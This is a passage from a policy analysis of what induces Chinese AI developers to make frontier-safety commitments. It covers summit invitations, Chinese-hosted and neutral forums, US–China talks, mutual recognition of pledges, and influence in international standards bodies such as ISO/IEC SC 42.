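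The statement from Zhipu's chief executive mentions no benefit to the company. Executives at two Emirati signatories came closer to saying that they valued being part of the group. The head of the Technology Innovation Institute was "delighted to join the other global AI players", and G42's technology chief was "proud to join this coalition". Most press releases include similar remarks, so these are weak evidence that even the Emirati organisations valued membership.

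There is no known evidence on whether summit invitations help AI developers recruit. A place at a summit might help a start-up that competes with ByteDance for researchers, but most researchers probably care more about a lab's models and computing power.

Credit at home is better documented, though mainly for institutions other than developers. The China AI Safety and Development Association presented itself in Paris as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, and Concordia AI found extensive coverage of it in Chinese state media. Officials evidently like Chinese organisations to represent the country well. For companies, commercial achievements seem to count for more. The Beijing government's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026) celebrated Zhipu's stock-market listing as a world first that put the city at the forefront of large models. Zhipu is not known to have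 earned similar praise for its signature in Seoul.

### What the dates suggest

The best evidence that summits attract signatures is when MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul list. They appeared on it on 7 February 2025, 45 days after signing commitments in China and three days before the Paris summit. They seem to have wanted to be listed before the summit began.

But 7 February is only the day the British government updated its web page, and the companies may have agreed earlier. The government didn't answer MLex's questions about the change. The American companies Nvidia and Magic were added in the same update, so the organisers may have been collecting names before the summit from anyone willing to sign.

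Of the four newcomers, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists published policies from Nvidia and Magic but none from the two Chinese companies. By that count, the Chinese companies got whatever standing the Seoul list gave them without publishing the policies that were supposed to follow.

Later events also don't suggest that summits give developers a strong incentive to sign. If they did, more companies should have signed the Seoul text as the New Delhi summit approached, but the UK government's page shows no new names. However, New Delhi was an easy summit to ignore, and its hosts weren't promoting the Seoul text.

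DeepSeek is a better test. In late January 2025, Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would sign in Paris. DeepSeek had joined the domestic pledge a month earlier and had just become famous around the world, so the organisers are very unlikely to have overlooked it, but it didn't sign. A company that is already famous has little to gain from being listed on a British web page. The biggest changes in Chinese developers' safety practices came in autumn 2026, months after the New Delhi summit and before the next one, due in Geneva in 2027.

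### Invitations without conditions

Alibaba and Tencent went to Bletchley without signing a safety pledge, and a host that wants China's biggest technology companies to attend will probably invite them again whether or not they sign one, so p0 is close to p1 for them. A start-up is less likely to be invited for its size alone, so signing can improve its chances more. That would fit the presence of three Chinese start-ups on the Seoul list, though three cases are too few to rule out chance.

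Western companies haven't had to earn their places either. Four major developers agreed at Bletchley to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of them had not yet given the institute this access. A month later, every company in Bletchley's testing group signed the new commitments in Seoul, and the British government congratulated them all.

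There is little sign so far that a place at a Western summit is a liability for Chinese developers at home. China's government signed the Bletchley Declaration and the summit statements in Paris and New Delhi, and Singer says it often praises Bletchley's role in AI governance. Zhipu suffered no visible penalty for joining an agreement in Seoul that its government had stayed out of.

The risk probably depends on the host and on what the company must hand over. A Chinese chief executive might not want to be photographed in New Delhi while India was joining an alliance against Chinese suppliers. Attending may also have offered little prestige, since one Chinese commentator quoted in ThePrint's *How China sees Delhi AI Summit* (2026) called the event a "giant tech carnival". Giving foreign governments access to unreleased models would be more sensitive than attending a summit, especially now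 that Beijing is tightening its control over AI exports.

### Should later invitations depend on published frameworks?

A host could invite only developers that have published a safety framework. Companies would then have to do some of the work before they were invited.

A host that applied the rule using METR's list would have turned away every Chinese company that signed the Seoul commitments. METR lists six signatories without a framework: Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, the American start-up Inflection AI, the French firm Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute. DeepSeek, which never signed, might now qualify because of the policy it published in December 2026. That seems right, because a detailed policy is worth more than a signature. But the host would need to define carefully what counts as a framework, to avoid disputes like the one over Zhipu's.

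An invitation may be enough to get a start-up to publish a safety framework but not to follow it. Suppose the invitation is worth more to the company than the effort of writing the framework, but less than releasing a model that the framework would eventually require it to hold back. The company then gains by publishing the framework and ignoring it, but loses if it complies. A host could ask for more, such as test results for every flagship model released since the last summit, but each extra demand makes the company more likely to decline the invitation.

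The main objection is that excluding companies would prevent the contact that summits are meant to create. Isabella Wilkinson of Chatham House, a British foreign-affairs think tank, told Perrigo that the core problem is getting countries and companies to meet in the first place. Chinese companies stayed away from the New Delhi summit even though it set no safety condition, which supports her view. The developers with the weakest safety work may also have the most to learn from meeting the others.

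Summit hosts may have little bargaining power anyway. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, points out that almost all frontier development happens in the United States and, to a lesser extent, China. Other countries therefore have little leverage over it.

The objection is convincing about attendance, but hosts have more than attendance to offer. Bletchley combined a large summit with a smaller session, and a future host could do the same, choosing who joins the smaller session by their conduct. Any major developer could attend the summit, but speaking slots, meetings with ministers and a mention in the official announcement would go to those that had published a framework and recent test results. Developers that hadn't published these would still hear how others test their models.

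This would probably appeal more to start-ups than to Alibaba, which can get a minister's attention without a summit. The host would also have to keep famous American companies off the stage if they failed the test. If it enforced the rule only against Chinese developers, they would reasonably see the rule as another restriction based on nationality and have no more reason to publish a framework than before.

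## Would a Chinese-hosted or neutral forum win more commitments?

One Chinese company signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and 17 signed the AIIA commitments seven months later. Chinese developers seem to prefer commitments made in China, but we can't tell from these counts how much the host mattered, because the AIIA commitments also require less. They set no threshold at which a developer must stop.

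The count also exaggerates the gap, because the 17 include companies such as China Mobile, which the organisers of a pledge on frontier models might never have invited. The difference is still large among the eight main developers. One signed in Seoul, another (MiniMax) followed nine months later, and seven signed at home.

### The host or the terms?

Sorting the pledges by both host and terms helps a little:

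| | Foreign host | Chinese host |
|---|---|---|
| Must hold back a model that is too dangerous | Seoul: one of the eight at first, two later | No pledge yet |
| No such duty | New Delhi, 2026: no known Chinese signatory | AIIA: seven of the eight |

No Chinese company is known to have signed in New Delhi, even though the terms were weak. This suggests that the host matters as well as the terms, but it is a poor test because the companies may have had other reasons to stay away.

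Nobody has tried the most useful combination, a Chinese host with strict terms. DeepSeek's December policy comes closest, since it borrows its red-line categories from a framework that two Chinese organisations wrote. But DeepSeek adopted the policy on its own and can change it without anyone else's agreement.

A Chinese host makes signing easier. If a text comes from a body under MIIT's guidance, companies know the government approves of it. Zhipu had no such assurance in Seoul and had to judge the political risk itself. A Chinese drafter can also leave out whatever Chinese companies or officials would find hardest to accept.

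The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Graylin and colleagues note that in China the word has more often referred to public safety and social stability than to loss of control. A company that promises *anquan* may mainly mean following content rules, while a foreign reader of the English version thinks of dangerous abilities. This ambiguity makes a Chinese text easier to sign but harder to compare with a foreign one.

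The host also affects who judges compliance. No one officially judges compliance with the Seoul commitments, so the public assessments come from American non-profits such as METR. CAICT collects reports from the AIIA signatories but publishes only part of what it learns. Most companies would probably prefer to have CAICT judge them, but outsiders learn less from its checks.

### Venues in China

The World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai is the obvious place to launch a stricter Chinese pledge. Major developers already attend, and in July 2026 they joined evaluators and standards bodies in technical workshops and international discussions. Xi Jinping gave the keynote for the first time in the conference's nine-year history, and a leading AI safety researcher joked to Triolo, a contributor to Graylin and colleagues' account, that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written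 by me".

Foreign experts also attend the conference. According to AI Safety in China (2026), Concordia AI's safety forum there included the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill. But no company is known to have signed a frontier-safety pledge at the conference in 2026.

Graylin and Triolo formed different impressions of how ready the developers are. Graylin heard that loss of control was largely absent from the labs' priorities, while Triolo saw a major change in thinking since the previous year. Triolo's examples are mostly research institutes, so both could be right.

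The China AI Safety and Development Association could help bring in foreign participants. It is a network of universities, state-backed laboratories and research groups under MIIT, launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which drew on dozens of interviews, found that the association's main function is to represent China abroad. Its experts include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

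The association is less suited to checking whether companies keep their promises. It doesn't test models itself, and its exact relationship with the government is unclear. Singer and colleagues think Beijing backs it mainly because it wants a part in global discussions.

Some of its members do test models, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory is probably the most capable of them. Its OpenCompass platform covers hundreds of benchmarks. But the laboratory also trains frontier models, so it would be judging its competitors. Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that it can demand access to companies' unreleased models, or that its findings automatically affect regulators' decisions.

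### WAICO

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the newest Chinese venue. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. It will be an independent intergovernmental body based in the city, and it aims to promote international cooperation on AI and make the technology "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

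The first signatories of the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). No major Western democracy joined. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

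Official accounts of the agreement mention no role for companies. Xi's promises at the conference were about spreading AI and required nothing of developers. According to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), China will offer developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, set up cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union, and promote a weather-warning system in 30 countries.

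UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who attended the signing, welcomed WAICO but said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)).

WAICO's member governments could still give Chinese developers a reason to publish safety results by agreeing to buy only models with published results. Indonesia, Brazil and Vietnam are large markets, and most Chinese developers increasingly depend on foreign revenue. But the members probably joined for training and cheap technology, and China promotes WAICO partly as a way to share both. A rule that excluded cheap Chinese models would work against those aims.

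Graylin describes two views of WAICO. The first is that China set it up to establish standards and make members dependent before the UN agrees on anything binding. The second is that its work on training and access to computing could support similar UN plans. Graylin thinks the first view is right about China's intentions and the second is right about what WAICO will do. Either way, a WAICO safety pledge would probably attract Chinese companies but few American ones.

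### Neutral venues

The United Nations has the widest membership. All its members could take part in the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. China has traditionally preferred to discuss such questions at the UN, so a Chinese company would run little political risk by supporting a UN text.

Several people in Shanghai also told Graylin, unprompted, that they would support an international standard for safety evaluation, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency's work and possibly linked to the UN.

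American opposition weakens the UN as a forum. At the November meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, President Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A UN pledge might therefore be politically easier for Chinese companies to sign but harder for American ones. Another weakness is that governments put building their own AI capacity first in the Geneva dialogue, while most non-government groups that made submissions ranked safety first.

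Singapore has had more success bringing the two countries' researchers together. In April 2025 it hosted a scientific meeting that included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as academics from Tsinghua University. The meeting produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities for AI safety. Companies didn't have to promise anything, which probably made it easier to attend. Such meetings could help produce tests that both sides trust, but they give a developer little reason to sign a pledge.

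Finland and Norway proposed an international monitoring body for AI in 2026. Both countries belong to NATO, so Beijing may not consider them neutral. A monitoring body would also need access to models or data centres, which is more sensitive than a scientific meeting.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its original membership criteria required a company to develop frontier models and show a strong commitment to safety. They didn't exclude companies of any nationality, but no Chinese developer is known to have joined.

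Members have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats, and they can withhold it from everyone else. Access to this information would be a useful inducement for Chinese companies. However, American labs have little wish to discuss their weaknesses with Chinese companies because they are trying to stop those companies from distilling their models. Zhipu's place on the Entity List would also make some technical exchanges legally difficult.

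### The American proposal to slow down

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American company Anthropic, published an essay on 12 September 2026 arguing that the leading labs must slow down how fast they improve their models. He said that doing this worldwide would require cooperation with China. Elon Musk of xAI agreed within hours, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would take similar steps.

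The essay also said that a Chinese lead in AI would be gravely dangerous, and it supported continued chip controls and stronger measures against distillation. China would therefore have to accept limits on its pace while the United States kept its lead.

The Chinese reaction was hostile. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, accused the American companies of trying to protect their dominance. It pointed out that Amodei's essay appeared the day after reports that Anthropic planned a huge share sale, and that the company was still buying enormous amounts of computing power. Liu Dian of Fudan University argued that stricter tests and audits would slow smaller competitors more than the leaders. Some Americans made the same complaint. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, called the proposal regulatory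 capture, meaning companies seeking rules that suit themselves.

The Chinese foreign ministry's much-quoted reply about fearmongering was to a question about the claim in Amodei's essay that a Chinese advantage would threaten American security, according to Global Times. The reply was narrower than it sounded, because it rejected the essay's view of the two countries as rivals more clearly than the idea of slowing down.

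Still, there is little reason to think Beijing would have accepted a pause on better terms. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told reporters that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, The News International reports. Su said Beijing sees AI as central to its sovereignty and has spent years catching up. Trump also opposed a slowdown, saying it would help China catch up.

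Some Chinese developers share Amodei's concerns. According to Thorbecke, Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie said that recursive self-improvement will require international cooperation to keep the world safe. Tang wasn't endorsing Amodei's plan, but Chinese developers might have been more receptive to part of it if it had come from a Chinese or neutral host.

### Talks between the two governments

The American and Chinese governments have discussed AI safety separately from the companies' pledges. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start an AI dialogue, which would end a two-year freeze on direct talks (AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026)). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would work out best practices for keeping AI models away from "nonstate actors" (ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas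 for AI Governance?* (2026)), which is hard to reconcile with releasing open weights that anyone can download.

On 20 September Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. The officials kept chip controls out of the talks, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. After the presidents met in Washington later that week, both governments said they would set up the system.

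The White House called the wider talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, while China's foreign ministry referred only to "AI". Bessent expected the talks to cover checks on advanced systems before release, but China's public summary didn't mention them. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government has said who would staff the incident channel or which incidents would count.

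The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November added little that would affect developers. Xi called for better coordination on safety risks and said AI should always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also said that Nvidia's H200 would remain the most advanced chip China could buy, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

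Neither government is known to have offered companies anything in return for making safety commitments. The talks could still help indirectly, because a Chinese company takes less political risk when it works with foreigners on a subject Xi has raised with Trump. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Some American experts doubt that Beijing wants more than the appearance of cooperation. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, argues that Beijing won't negotiate on AI safety in good faith, and recommends a narrow dialogue backed by stronger export controls. A former Biden administration official interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* recalled that China at first refused to discuss AI safety, partly because of export controls, but changed its mind when it saw that other countries expected the two powers to lead and that talking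 carried little risk.

There is distrust on the Chinese side too. People in Shanghai told Graylin they were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement.

### Two pledges that recognise each other

Chinese and Western developers might not need to sign the same document. Each group could sign a text written at home, and a customer, regulator or summit host could accept either one. The London Metal Exchange did something similar when it accepted the Chinese minerals guide alongside foreign standards, but only after checking that the guide met the OECD's minimum requirements.

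Graylin reports that speakers at a session in Shanghai made a similar case for AI. They argued that countries with different laws can cooperate if they agree on how their rules connect, using shared terms and tests and a common way to report incidents. Their precedent was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules to avoid dangerous encounters between the American and Soviet navies while they remained adversaries.

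The AIIA commitments aren't ready for this. Two texts would need at least three things in common:

| | What both texts would have to include | Chinese work to build on | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | The same description of abilities that are too dangerous to release | Red lines in the framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory | DeepSeek's levels move when competitors' models improve |
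| Tests | The same tasks and number of attempts, with removable safeguards taken off open-weight models | The laboratory's study using British test software | Developers can train on tests that evaluators publish |
| Reporting | Results for the exact version before release, and the same categories of incident | DeepSeek's promise to explain its release decisions in model cards | Trade secrets, and limits on sending data abroad |

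Agreeing on thresholds would achieve little without agreeing on tests. Suppose both texts forbid the release of any model that can complete a simulated attack on a company network by itself. Kimi K3 completed one such attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, a tester who tries once has a 10% chance of seeing it succeed. A tester who tries ten times has a chance of

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

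The same model could easily pass under one pledge and fail under the other, although both contain the same rule, if one tester tries only once to make the model break it and the other tries more than once. A developer that could choose its tester would prefer the one who tries once.

The case for a Chinese-hosted pledge is strongest for open-weight models, because an attacker needs only one dangerous model. If two of eight developers hold theirs back and the other six publish, the restraint of the two achieves very little. A pledge therefore has to cover nearly every developer. Only the Chinese-hosted AIIA commitments have come close, and Moonshot has not signed them.

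Wide membership doesn't help if the text lets everyone publish anyway, as the AIIA commitments do. Weak pledges could still help if institutions tighten them over time. CAICT's later advice to set risk limits is some evidence that this happens, but the 2025 revision of the AIIA text added no red lines.

Recognising a Chinese pledge could also weaken the stricter one. If a customer accepted the AIIA commitments as equal to the Seoul ones, developers would choose the easier text, and American companies would soon ask for equally lenient terms. So a customer or host should recognise a Chinese text only if it contains the common thresholds, tests and reporting, and should withdraw recognition if the tests stop.

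Sceptics also worry that cooperation could make China's safety rules, which are largely about controlling information, look more legitimate abroad. Graylin acknowledges this risk, though a narrow agreement would reduce it. He thinks joint work against the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons has the best chance in China, and such work wouldn't require accepting Chinese content rules. But starting with misuse would postpone tests for loss of control, which many safety researchers consider at least as important.

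Washington is unlikely to recognise a Chinese pledge soon, but Switzerland might, since it will host the next AI summit in Geneva in 2027 and belongs to neither NATO nor the EU. It could treat a Chinese text that met the common minimum as equal to the Seoul commitments without waiting for Washington and Beijing to agree.

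## Can influence in standards bodies be used as an inducement?

Chinese and Western safety pledges could be mutually recognised only if they relied on the same tests, and international standards bodies spend much of their time agreeing on tests. Chinese companies want influence in these bodies because standards affect how easily they can sell abroad. But they can already take part without promising anything about safety, so a seat could probably work as an inducement only in smaller groups that choose their own members.

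### How an international AI standard is made

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have run a joint committee on AI, called SC 42, since 2017. The American standards body ANSI provides its secretariat, according to ISO. SC 42's parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1, covers all of information technology and includes 47 national bodies and more than 4,500 experts, according to its *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (2026).

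Countries are the members of SC 42, and each has one vote. A company takes part by getting its national standards body to appoint its staff as experts. ISO/IEC (2026) set out how a draft becomes a standard in a single rulebook, which was due to take effect on 5 October 2026, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026):

1. **Proposal.** A national body or an approved outside organisation proposes a standard and nominates a project leader. Two-thirds of the active members voting must agree, and in all but small committees at least five of them must supply experts.
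2. **Drafting.** A working group writes the text and tries to reach consensus.
3. **Comments.** National bodies comment on the draft. The committee's chair decides whether there is consensus, and no single country has a veto.
4. **Vote.** All national bodies can vote, including those that only observe the committee. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the active members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
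5. **Publication.** This sometimes follows a second vote under the same rule.

Suppose 30 active members vote, 20 for a draft and 10 against. The draft fails because a third of the votes are negative. If ten observer countries also vote in favour, the negative share falls to 10 out of 40, exactly a quarter, and the draft passes. Support from countries that do little of the committee's work can therefore decide a close vote. Zhu, Sinkkonen and Mattlin write in *Strategic technology competition revisited* that China increasingly directs its standards diplomacy at developing countries.

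A committee can also publish a Technical Specification, a less formal document for subjects that are still developing. Publication requires support from only two-thirds of the active members who vote.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency whose members are governments, but companies can pay to join its standards work and submit drafts. The IEEE, an engineers' association based in the United States, is more open. Its AI working groups include industry experts, academics and policymakers, according to *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), and a draft needs 75% approval in the final ballot.

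None of these bodies can force anyone to follow a standard. Zhu and colleagues explain that a standard gains force when a law makes it a condition of selling in a market, or when a government cites it in purchasing rules. A standard can also influence other standards. For example, the European committee that writes standards for the AI Act draws on an ISO/IEC guide to AI risk management, according to SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026).

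### What Chinese companies already do there

More than 100 Chinese experts were registered in SC 42 by December 2025, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025). Chinese experts led two of its five working groups, on data and on computational approaches to AI. They had led the writing of six published documents and were leading five more. ISO's page for the committee lists 59 standards, so China has probably led between a tenth and a fifth of the work.

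The Chinese government gives a much larger number. In November 2026 its market regulator said that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). Of these, 49 are for particular uses of AI, such as smart cities and manufacturing, and 29 are more general. The total includes work outside SC 42 and some unfinished standards, so it doesn't show that China's role grew sevenfold in a year.

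Among individual companies, Huawei and Alibaba have the best-documented roles. At a meeting in Beijing in April 2026, Huawei reported on SC 42, CAICT on the ITU, and Alibaba on standards for AI agents at the Internet Engineering Task Force, another open body. Staff of Alibaba's cloud business also contribute to SC 42's guidance on the risks of generative AI, a project China leads.

Of the eight main developers, SESEC named only Alibaba as attending the April meeting. The others may have been there, since more than 30 people attended. But standards work suits large companies that can spare an engineer for years. DeepSeek and Moonshot, which have fewer staff, may not think it worthwhile.

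Few of the Chinese-led documents deal with frontier safety. The closest is a 2024 Technical Specification on controllability, people's ability to take control of an automated system. The guidance on generative AI, also a Technical Specification, covers deepfakes and model poisoning. Neither subject would lead a developer to withhold model weights.

### What influence is worth to a company

The most valuable result of influence in a standards body is a standard that fits the company's own products. An open-weight developer, for example, will struggle to pass a test designed for developers that host their models and can update the safeguards. If one of its engineers takes part in drafting the test, that engineer can object to the design.

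A company that takes part in developing a standard also learns early what it will require. This matters most if the standard later becomes law, as some Chinese pledges have. Under ISO and IEC rules, a project can run for three years before automatic cancellation, or four with an extension. Chinese developers release new flagship models much faster than that, so knowing early how to organise risk management is more useful to them than knowing early about a test designed for today's models.

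The third benefit is lower compliance costs. SESEC says that China's national standard for assessing how well organisations manage AI risk draws on the same ISO/IEC guide as the European work, so a company could build one process and use much of it in both places. *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* (付, 2026) quotes Fan Kefeng, a Chinese standards official, as saying that EU bodies use a Chinese-led standard on data quality as an important reference when they assess AI compliance. Fan helps run the institute that coordinates China's work in SC 42, so he has reason to stress that work's success. The standard's use as a reference also doesn't by itself give legal protection to companies that follow it.

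International standards don't always save Chinese companies from doing the work twice. Alibaba Cloud's experts are also the main drafters of a proposed Chinese standard on generative AI risks. One of them said the Chinese standard would borrow the framework of the international guidance, but the technical specifications were unlikely to apply directly in China. The Chinese text will probably differ too much to count even as a modified version of the international one.

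Companies evidently still think standards work is worthwhile. Participants in the April meeting concluded that standards had become critical for access to foreign markets, and Zhu and colleagues report that the Chinese state pays companies for distinguished contributions.

### Can anyone withhold it?

SC 42 does not make safety a condition of taking part. It can limit how many experts each country sends, but the national body chooses them, so Beijing decides which Chinese companies take part. Beijing could reserve places for companies that publish safety results, but there is no sign that it does. A foreign government could not reward a Chinese signatory by giving it a seat or by keeping its competitors out. For most companies, p1 and p0 are therefore nearly equal, however much they value the influence.

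A safety record might still help informally. Zhu and colleagues note that Chinese proposals have met growing scepticism in international standards bodies. Delegates might be more willing to trust a draft standard on dangerous abilities if it came from a company that tests its own models and publishes the results, though there is no direct evidence of this.

American export controls made it harder for Chinese and American companies to work on standards together, and the US government later eased them. After it put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, American companies couldn't be sure whether a technical discussion with Huawei's staff in a standards meeting counted as an illegal export. Some stopped sharing information, according to BIS's *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations*, and standards bodies became less willing to meet in the United States. BIS exempted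 standards work with Huawei in 2020, then extended the exemption to most listed companies in 2022 and to all restricted users in July 2024.

In its present form, the exemption takes technology and software outside the export rules when someone releases them for standards work, as long as they meet two conditions, which BIS's *Patents and standards-related activity* sets out:

- The technology or software is of a low-level kind that faces few or no export controls, or belongs to certain categories of encryption and spacecraft technology.
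- The standard is already public, or the participants intend to publish it.

That was the wording in June 2025. The section was still in the regulations in January 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, and there is no known sign that the government has withdrawn it since.

The exemption lets Zhipu, which is on the Entity List, discuss a draft safety standard with American engineers. It would apply even if Zhipu had never signed the Seoul commitments. The US government could limit the exemption to listed companies that make safety commitments, which would give Zhipu something in return for its signature. But American engineers would then again have to check who was in the room before they spoke. That would risk driving American companies out of standards work, which BIS decided was a bigger threat to national security than letting listed companies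 see some low-level technology.

### Smaller groups that choose their members

Companies and evaluators also write technical rules in small groups, which can set their own conditions for joining. Chen and Feng report in *New AI supply chain standard brings together Ant, Tencent, Baidu and Microsoft* that Ant Group, Tencent and Baidu published a security standard for language model supply chains with Microsoft, Google and Meta in September 2024. The standard covers data leaks, tampering with models and suppliers that break the rules. Chinese and American companies can evidently write a standard together when they face the same threats. The Chinese companies aren't known to have made a safety commitment in exchange for taking part.

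A group working on frontier safety could offer developers a part in three kinds of work:

| Work | What the developer gains | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods: which tasks, how many attempts, which safeguards to remove | It learns early how outsiders will judge its models and can challenge unfair conditions | It argues for conditions that its models can pass |
| Test suites: the questions and tasks themselves | It can point out faulty questions | It trains its models on the answers |
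| Incident formats: what to report, and in what form | One report could satisfy several authorities | It argues for a narrow definition of an incident |

A say in evaluation methods is probably the best thing to offer, because small choices in the method make a large difference to scores. DeepSeek's safety scores fell sharply when Concordia AI's testers tried hard to get around its safeguards, so a developer has good reason to care how hard testers must try under the standard. The group could let developers debate the method while independent evaluators kept the test questions private.

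Incident-reporting formats are a safer place to start because they contain no test answers that could leak. The American and Chinese governments could also use them for the incident channel they have agreed to set up.

The group should admit developers based on what they have published, such as a safety framework and test results for their latest flagship model, because signing a commitment takes so little effort. Like a summit invitation, a seat might persuade a developer to publish these things, but probably not to hold back a profitable model.

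Even that offers a developer little if no regulator, cloud host or customer asks about the group's tests. One way to get a test adopted is through SC 42, where MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, can propose new standards and appoint experts. It could submit a small group's method, although the national bodies would still have to vote on it. National AI safety institutes could also publish the test themselves. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites an argument that their expertise would let them write standards faster than ISO and IEC, though people might see the results as less legitimate.

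The American exemption limits how exclusive such a group can be. BIS says a standards body may charge for membership and still count as publishing its standards, but only if anyone interested can pay to join. A selective group would therefore probably have to release its finished standard to everyone, though it could still reserve the drafting for its members. A private test suite would be harder to fit within the exemption, so American participants might need a licence to share it with Zhipu, which is on the Entity List. Most other Chinese developers aren't on the list and would face fewer restrictions.

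### Would this let China define safety?

China's government openly wants more say over international standards. Zhu and colleagues analysed 38 Chinese policy documents on AI standards and found the aim of taking Chinese standards abroad in 19 of them. Some of the documents describe standards as a source of "discursive power", meaning influence over how others discuss a subject. The Star reported in *China prepares to unseat US in fight for AI market* (2025) that Huawei's prominence in standards groups attracted scrutiny after China had tried for years to shape the rules for technologies such as 5G.

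China's attempt to promote WAPI, its security standard for wireless networks, shows that it wants to shape technical standards but has limited power to do so. WAPI allowed more state control than Wi-Fi's own security standard. In 2003 China planned to require WAPI in every wireless device sold in the country, but gave way after foreign governments and companies objected. Wi-Fi became the global standard, and WAPI remained compulsory only in more sensitive places such as government departments.

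Voting rules make it hard for China to write its political censorship into an SC 42 standard, since at least two-thirds of the active members voting would have to agree. Chinese companies may not want that either, since AI developers generally don't share the authorities' interest in social stability, according to Zhu and colleagues. A more realistic danger is that a project leader steers a standard towards deepfakes and data quality and leaves out dangerous abilities. Other countries might accept it because nothing in it is objectionable. A developer could then claim to meet an international safety standard without ever testing whether its model can help someone make a weapon. Western developers have the same commercial interest in an easy standard.

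There is little evidence for the usual reply, that companies are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. It is plausible, because a developer that has agreed to a test can't easily dismiss it later as a foreign trick. But Alibaba Cloud's experts helped with the international guidance on generative AI and still planned to depart from it substantially in China. In the studies of Chinese factories, which hadn't written the standard, compliance depended on whether customers cared and checked.

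Chinese developers should therefore help design the tests, but no developer, Chinese or Western, should have the deciding vote on how much danger is acceptable. A group could also publish any member's objections alongside the method, so that outsiders could see which companies had argued for an easier test.

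## Do Western inducements strengthen a strategic rival?

Most of what Western governments and companies could offer in return for a safety commitment might also help a Chinese developer build better models. A developer that joined a group designing safety tests, for example, could learn how to improve its own model. Many people in Washington regard Chinese AI as a threat, and for them such help could easily do more harm than the commitment does good. The effect on a company's abilities ranges from almost nothing for a mention in a summit announcement to a great deal for computing power.

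### The case against offering them

Chris McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, thinks Beijing treats safety talks as a way to get technology. At the two governments' 2024 dialogue, McGuire writes, the US sent technical experts to explain the shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. McGuire estimates the American lead in AI at eight months and argues that a smaller lead would make Chinese cyberattacks and military operations more dangerous.

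Trust can also earn a developer money. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded in November 2026 that China gives away model weights as a strategy to make other countries dependent, and that its developers have now begun to charge. If a Western government praised a developer's safety work, hesitant customers might buy from it, and it could spend the revenue on chips and researchers.

*Red Lines* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, raises the same concern about dependence. It recommends that the US Commerce Department publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. A government that published such assessments while honouring the same developer at a summit would confuse buyers.

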